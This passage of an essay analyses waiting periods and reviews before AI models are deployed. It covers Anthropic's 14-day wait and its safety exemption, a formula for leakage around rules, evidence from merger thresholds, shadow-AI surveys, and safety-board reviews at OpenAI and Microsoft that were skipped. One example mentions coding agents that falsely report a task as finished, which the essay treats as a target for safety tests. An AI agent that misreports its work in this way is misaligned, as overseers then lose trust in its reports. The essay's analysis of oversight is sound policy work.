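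Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks safety requires years, so no wait that fits within the lead would be long enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

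The two men disagree more about how hard safety is than about the waiting period. A domestic wait is worth the time lost in the race if a few extra months of work can make the next few models safe. If the problem takes a decade to solve, the wait is useful mainly as practice for an international agreement.

### Whether the rule protects the leaders

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, usually by making it harder for new companies to compete.

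The accusation is more plausible for some parts of the November plan, such as mandatory audits and embedded evaluators, which large companies can more easily afford, than for the waiting period. The wait most burdens a company that has just trained a much better model and wants to use it. The plan also applies only to companies at or near the frontier.

Still, the details could favour the leaders. If the law judges whether a model is "significantly" more capable by comparing it with the same company's previous model, a challenger making a big leap to catch up would have to wait, while a leader making frequent small improvements might not. Comparing it with the best model in the industry would avoid this, because the challenger would have to wait only when it moved ahead.

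*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to do the company much damage. That might support a suspicion of regulatory capture, but it would also make sense if a 14-day delay costs the company little, and one morning's trading isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

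### Catching up after a wait

Progress might also speed up after a restriction ends and make up the lost time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers this possibility for limits on training compute. This catch-up happens only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and developers can then recover most of the progress they missed.

When a limit on training ends, a company can catch up by using its idle chips and the better methods that Wang expected developers to build up during a pause. The six-week pretraining delay has some of this effect, which helps explain why Lifland's estimate is only two or three days.

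When a wait delays the use of a model in research, less of the lost progress can be recovered later. In the simple calculation, researchers who lose a month because they had a slower assistant never recover it, even if the government later repeals the wait. No stock of unused research builds up during that month. In practice they could recover a little by saving their hardest problems until the new model is available.

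felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to that period and could even shorten it. Since nobody knows when the critical period will come, he prefers measures that governments can tighten or loosen, such as adjustable caps or taxes. The proposed waiting period has some of this flexibility, because an agency could lengthen it. It also applies again with each new model, so nobody has to guess the right year to begin.

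### Safety research and capability research

Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work gives that work a head start. In the simple calculation with a two-month wait, the fourth model takes 2.5 months to build. Capabilities researchers spend the first two of those months with the older, slower assistant and complete the equivalent of 12 months of unaided research. A safety team of the same size can use the newest assistant throughout and completes the equivalent of 20 months. Without the wait, both groups would complete 12 months' worth.

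So the wait could help safety even if it barely changed when the next model arrived. With a half-month wait, the advantage is smaller, about 14 months of safety research to 12 of capability research. Both figures assume that AI speeds up the two kinds of research equally. The advantage would shrink if safety work depended more on slow human judgement, for example about whether a model's reasoning is honest.

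The exemption also creates the hardest question about the rule, because a lot of research is useful for both safety and capabilities. Suppose a safety team asks the new model to build a test that detects when a coding agent falsely reports that it has finished a task. The test makes agents safer, but a capability team can also use it to train its next agent, which will then finish more tasks and sell better. Similarly, a security engineer who rewrites the training software to make it harder to attack may also make it faster.

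Anthropic's wording covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so whether a project is covered depends on what the researcher intends. Honest staff can apply this test easily because they usually know what they are working on, but an outsider can't easily check their intent, and a team in a hurry could call its project safety research.

A rule about where the results go would be easier to check. During the wait, the safety team could use the new model freely, but nobody could copy the code, data or tests it produced into the systems that train the next model. Someone outside both teams could approve exceptions for urgent security repairs. This would delay some good safety improvements by two weeks, which seems a small harm. A 90-day wait would do more harm, because a fix for dishonest agents might miss the next training run.

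METR's staff, who have employee-like access at Anthropic, could compare the new model's usage records with changes to the training systems. If they kept finding that capability teams had adopted work from projects labelled as safety within days of the wait's end, the company would know that the exemption for safety work was too broad. It could then narrow the exemption before extending the wait beyond 14 days.

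## How waits and reviews are avoided

A research team can avoid Anthropic's 14-day wait, without asking anyone, by labelling its capability work as safety work. Other people keep requests just below the size that triggers a review, use unapproved tools, or launch first and leave the review for later. Whether a rule still reduces harm depends on how often people avoid it in these ways and how dangerous it is when they do.

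### How much leakage a rule can bear

Suppose a rule covers a share k of risky expansions and stops a share e of those. Some of the stopped expansions reappear by another route. Let d be that share, which is the leakage, and let m be the harm a rerouted expansion does, as a multiple of the harm it would have done through the official channel. If all the risky expansions would have been equally harmful, then

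net reduction in harm = k × e × (1 − d × m)

Suppose a rule covers 70 per cent of risky expansions and stops half of those, but 40 per cent of the stopped ones happen anyway through a route that avoids the rule. If that route is no more dangerous than the official one, harm falls by 21 per cent. If it is twice as dangerous, harm falls by only 7 per cent. If it is 2.5 times as dangerous, the rule has no net effect on harm, and above that it increases harm.

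| Harm of a rerouted expansion (m) | Net reduction with 20% leakage | Net reduction with 40% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 21% |
| 2 | 21% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 17.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 7% | −21% |

In the earlier retail example, half of the business units faced a wait. Without it, those units would have had about 90 refund agents. The wait kept 30 of them off the official route, but 15 of those 30 reappeared on borrowed staff logins. Within that half, k is 1, e is one third and d is one half, so the number of refund agents falls by a sixth. If each agent on a borrowed login does twice as much damage as one on the official route, the wait has no benefit. Switching reduces the benefit of gun waiting periods less, because the usual substitutes for a gun are less lethal. For suicide, m is about 0.6, so the wait saves lives even if everyone switches to another method.

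A company disappointed with its rule can gain more by closing the detours than by making the rule stricter. With 40 per cent leakage and a detour that is twice as dangerous, raising the share of requests the rule stops from 50 to 80 per cent raises the net reduction from 7 to 11 per cent. Halving the leakage instead raises it to 21 per cent. A stricter rule may also drive more people to the detour, and if leakage rose to 50 per cent, the benefit would disappear.

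### Staying under a threshold

American merger law provides unusually good evidence on this kind of avoidance because it combines a waiting period with a size limit, which Congress once changed abruptly. Before 1976, rival companies often merged quietly and hoped to be too entangled to separate by the time the government noticed. The government's challenge to one gas company's purchase of its only potential rival lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies report larger deals in advance and wait 10 to 30 days before completing them. Competition law applies equally to smaller deals, but companies don't have to report them.

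In 2001 the threshold for reporting mergers rose from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) examines the deals that no longer had to be reported. Investigations of these deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. There was no similar rise in mergers between companies that didn't compete, which were less likely to be challenged in a review, or in mergers between competitors that were still large enough to report. Wollmann estimates that the change led to as many as 324 extra mergers between competitors a year.

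The review had evidently been deterring many deals before anyone proposed them. A count of refusals would have missed almost all of this effect, because the authorities blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it.

Some companies also adjust their deals to fit under the threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, examined American deals from 2001 to 2019 and found 28 to 45 per cent more deals than expected just below it. These deals more often included terms that leave room to set a lower price, such as payments that depend on later results, or a job for the seller's chief executive. The excess did not appear in industries that are always exempt, or around the next year's threshold, so chance or a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain it. Most of it came from companies buying rivals. A later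 analysis described by Financial Forum found the same pattern.

Still, these deals are a fairly small part of the problem. Kepler and colleagues estimate that reviewing them would have increased the number of in-depth investigations by 4 to 6 per cent. Most deals that escape review are small enough to do so without any adjustment, so the rule's limited coverage (k) is a larger weakness than leakage (d).

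Around 4,000 American dialysis clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only about half of these changes had to be reported to the antitrust authorities, according to Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*. When a reportable purchase would have left patients with very little local choice, the authorities made the buyer give up the clinic in up to 90 per cent of cases. They almost never did so when the purchase was exempt, even if it created a local monopoly.

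Wollmann found no cluster of dialysis deals just below the notification threshold, and attributes this to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification. That may be right, but a buyer could often acquire a dozen clinics without reaching the threshold, so few buyers needed to avoid it.

Stapp objects that the 2019 study can't show that the extra mergers did harm, since its industry categories are much broader than real markets and companies may have merged more simply because merging had become cheaper. The dialysis study did find harm in one industry, where patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent after exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, also found less research spending and weaker competition after unreported mergers than after reported ones.

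If AI reviews applied only above a size threshold, teams would have a similar incentive to stay below it. Suppose the retailer reviews any refund agent with a limit above $100, and the support team asks for a $99 limit. If the team had wanted $150, the rule has still done some good by reducing how much the agent can refund at a time, whereas a buyer whose merger falls just below the threshold still gets the whole company. But the team could undo the benefit of the lower limit by letting the agent issue two refunds on one order, or by asking for three agents that serve the same customers.

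The usual countermeasure is an *aggregation rule*, which adds up related requests and applies the threshold to the total. The retailer, for example, could count everything that a team's agents can pay out on one order. Wang's proposed wait before internal use treats small gains in capability similarly, by comparing each new model with the last one that was subject to the wait.

The total has to include every form of payment. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* reports that many of the unreported deals would have crossed the reporting threshold if it had counted debt and deferred payments. A retailer that counts only cash refunds would likewise miss store credit and free replacements.

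Aggregation requires somebody to keep an inventory of permissions and decide which requests belong together, and a team with many harmless agents will eventually face a full review over a trivial addition. Random checks are a cheaper supplement. If the retailer receives 1,000 requests below the limit each year and reviews one in 20, at $10 per review, it spends $500 a year, and a team that asks for $99 can no longer count on avoiding review.

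### AI tools that nobody approved

Many employees use AI at work without their employer's approval, which the trade press calls *shadow AI*. Estimates of how many vary widely. In August 2025 the security news site Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed Americans, and 59 per cent said they used unapproved AI tools for work. Among executives and senior managers the share was 93 per cent, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports a lower figure, up to one third, from a survey of 6,000 staff at large organisations by the computer maker Lenovo. BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft, put the share at 49 per cent, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026).

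Companies that sell security products benefit from reporting high figures, so independent research is more useful here. Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that only 40 per cent of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI chatbots, while employees at over 90 per cent regularly used personal ones for work, according to Fortune (2025). The second figure is a share of companies, and a company may be counted even if only a few of its employees did this.

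Slow approval is a plausible reason why employees avoid review. NANDA's researchers describe employees adapting consumer tools to their own needs and bypassing their company's approval process. Thomson Reuters says the same of government offices, where buying new software can take a long time and a free chatbot is available at once. Digitalisation World's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* reports a survey in which 63 per cent of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI tools without oversight if the company offered no approved option.

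But slow approval can't be the whole explanation. In early 2026 the research firm Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. Among those who already had approved AI tools, 88 per cent also used personal ones for work, mainly to save time, according to Dynamic Business. Some of them may have been waiting for approval of a better tool, but many probably preferred the one they used at home. Settling the question would require comparing companies that approve tools quickly with companies that approve them slowly, which none of these surveys does.

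The surveys can't be used to estimate d either, because leakage is the share of blocked expansions that reappear. Most people who paste a report into a personal chatbot never asked for permission, so no request was blocked. Some don't know that they need permission. In a 2026 survey reported by Fortune (2026), 34 per cent of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved.

A personal chatbot is also usually less risky than an agent that can move money. The closest figure for agents comes from the Digitalisation World article, in which about 51 per cent of respondents had connected AI tools to other systems without the IT department's approval.

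A company could reduce unapproved use with a *fast lane* that answers low-risk requests within a day or so. Wollmann suggests a version of this for mergers, with a much simpler filing form for small deals, so that the authorities at least learn about them. A fast lane will also let some risky requests through.

A fast lane may be worth having even if the rule then stops fewer requests. In the example where the rule covers 70 per cent of risky expansions, the detour is twice as dangerous as the official route. If a fast lane cuts the share of requests stopped from 50 to 40 per cent but halves leakage from 40 to 20 per cent, the net reduction in harm rises from 7 to about 17 per cent. Even if leakage fell only to 37 per cent, the net reduction would be slightly more than 7 per cent. The Gartner result suggests that the fall will be modest, since speed alone won't win over people who prefer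 another tool.

As with any sorting by risk, eligibility for the fast lane should depend on facts that teams can't easily distort. A reviewer should also recheck a sample of the cases that went through it.

Penalties are the other obvious remedy. In the survey reported by Fortune, 78 per cent of executives wanted to discipline people for unapproved use, but only 21 per cent of workers had ever been warned about AI policy. Punishing people under a rule nobody has explained to them would be unfair and probably useless.

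A penalty has to be large to deter people if detection is unlikely. Suppose using an unapproved AI agent saves a team $2,000 and the company has a one-in-ten chance of finding out. A team that weighs only money will go ahead unless the penalty exceeds $20,000. Few employers would impose that on a support worker, so improving detection is usually more practical.

An employee who uses unapproved AI may be the wrong person to punish. In a Cybernews survey reported by MarketingProfs, 57 per cent said their direct manager knew about their unapproved use and supported it. Harsh penalties also lead people to hide what they are doing, and a hidden agent is harder to fix than one the company knows about. A company could instead let staff declare an unapproved agent without punishment, and punish only those who conceal one afterwards.

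### Launches without the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a letter to OpenAI from two members of Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024). OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test (Madhyamam Online, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*).

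OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test through official channels. In a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

Altman also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the reporter Keach Hagey.

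Another case came out in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, then a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and she sent the model to the board to be safe (Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She said under oath that Altman had not been telling the truth, but her testimony gives only her side of the conversation.

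These cases show how easily companies can skip reviews. Microsoft already had the model, so it could start a test without anybody's signature. In Murati's case, the review went ahead only because she asked a second person. The cases don't show how often companies skip reviews, because most of the cases came to light through insiders who had fallen out with the company.

A company can also go through the formal steps of a review and achieve little. Warren and Trahan cite a former employee who called OpenAI's safety work before one launch "rushed and not very solid". That launch would still appear as a success in a log of completed reviews. OpenAI said in May 2024 that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and made recommendations before release.

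The most direct way to prevent this is to make the launch physically depend on approval. The retailer could give the payment system's owner sole power to switch refunds on, and tell the owner to do so only after getting a written decision directly from the reviewer. A partner that holds a copy of a model needs the same arrangement, or a contract with penalties for using the model early. The drawback is that one person's absence can delay a launch, so the company needs a deputy with the same authority and instructions.

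Warren and Trahan also asked OpenAI for two things that any company could produce: a list of every time a product had bypassed its safety rules, and a statement of when a bypass would be allowed. Few companies publish such a list, probably because it would embarrass them.

### Early requests and permanent emergencies

A team that files its request on the first day of development can finish the waiting period before there is anything to test. It might also file 30 requests in January in case it needs them and end up using four. The reviewers would waste time on the other 26, and the team would hold old approvals for tools that have since changed.

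Early notice helps reviewers plan their work, so the retailer should welcome it but start the waiting period only when the team submits the version it intends to use. Approvals could also lapse if nobody uses them within 60 days. Both rules will sometimes hurt a careful team, because its launch may be delayed beyond the 60 days or a late repair may restart the waiting period. As with retrained models, a short second check limited to what has changed would reduce both problems.

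Emergency exceptions are harder to control because each one tends to look reasonable. If a payment failure leaves thousands of customers without refunds, a manager might let an untested agent handle the backlog. The next month, another manager can cite that exception when asking for the same treatment before a holiday sale. If 30 per cent of the risky requests that a rule covers eventually go through as emergencies, the rule's coverage in the earlier example falls from 70 to 49 per cent. The net reduction in harm falls from 21 to 15 per cent, even if the emergency route is no more dangerous than the official one.

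Senior people may get exceptions most easily. In a 2026 survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for handling technical failures, 81 per cent of respondents believed that their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders than to other staff. The survey measured only what people believe, but the Cybernews figure for executives' own use of unapproved tools makes this belief plausible.

An exception does less damage if it has an end date. The retailer could record who asked for it, who agreed and why, and have the agent's extra power expire after three days unless somebody completes the ordinary review. The manager who wants the exception shouldn't also grant it. Expiry should apply only to added powers, because an emergency change that restricts a faulty agent should stay in place until someone has looked at it.

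The retailer could also limit each department to, say, five exceptions a year. A limit makes managers think before they use an exception, but a sixth request may be for a real emergency. Requiring a more senior person to approve the sixth would be safer than refusing it outright.

### Records that separate prevention from rerouting

A log of requests can't show where an avoided request went, so an organisation also needs records from outside the approval process.

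| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every request, with dates, powers sought and final outcome | Requests that teams withdrew, reduced or merely postponed |
| The sizes of requests before and after the rule | Requests that teams sized to stay under a threshold |
| Agents actually running, from payment, network and expense records | Unapproved tools and borrowed logins |
| Exceptions, with the reason, the approver and the end date | Skipped reviews and emergencies that never end |
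| Losses from each agent, by the route it took | Whether the detour is more dangerous |

Clusters of requests just below a threshold are easy to look for. Suppose 12 teams a year asked for refund limits between $80 and $99 before the retailer introduced its $100 threshold, and 40 did afterwards, while requests for $100 to $150 fell from 35 to 10. Most of the missing larger requests have probably moved below the threshold. People like prices that end in 99, so the retailer should check whether requests also cluster just below $100 in a part of the business where the threshold is $200. It should then look at the total refunded per order, which will show whether the teams accepted a lower limit or found a way to pay out the same amount.

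Unapproved agents are harder to find, because people who avoid a review also have a reason to avoid leaving records. After the merger threshold rose in 2001, deals with no published price increased by nearly 50 per cent relative to other deals over the following decade. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from company accounts. Publicly traded American companies must report how much cash they spend on acquisitions each year, so if one spent $60 million on two deals and announced a price of $25 million for the first, the second must have cost $35 million. Most of the hidden deals turned out to be worth between about $10 million and $100 million, so the original threshold would have applied to most of them.

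A retailer can use the same subtraction. If it spent $100,000 on AI services and its approved tools cost $85,000, someone should ask what the other $15,000 paid for. This won't reveal agents that use employees' logins, but if an employee's account issues 400 refunds an hour or is active through the night, an agent is probably using it.

The harm done by agents that bypass review is the hardest quantity to measure, because teams that avoid review may have had worse agents to begin with. In the retail group's experiment, the best comparison for the 15 units with borrowed logins is similar units in the half that never had to wait. If the hidden agents lose $1,800 a month each and the comparable official ones lose $1,000, the ratio m is 1.8. If half of the blocked agents also reappear as hidden ones, the wait reduces harm among the units that faced it by only about 3 per cent. One large theft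 among the 15 could mean that the wait increased harm overall, so the group would need to keep tracking losses for a year or more before deciding whether to keep it.
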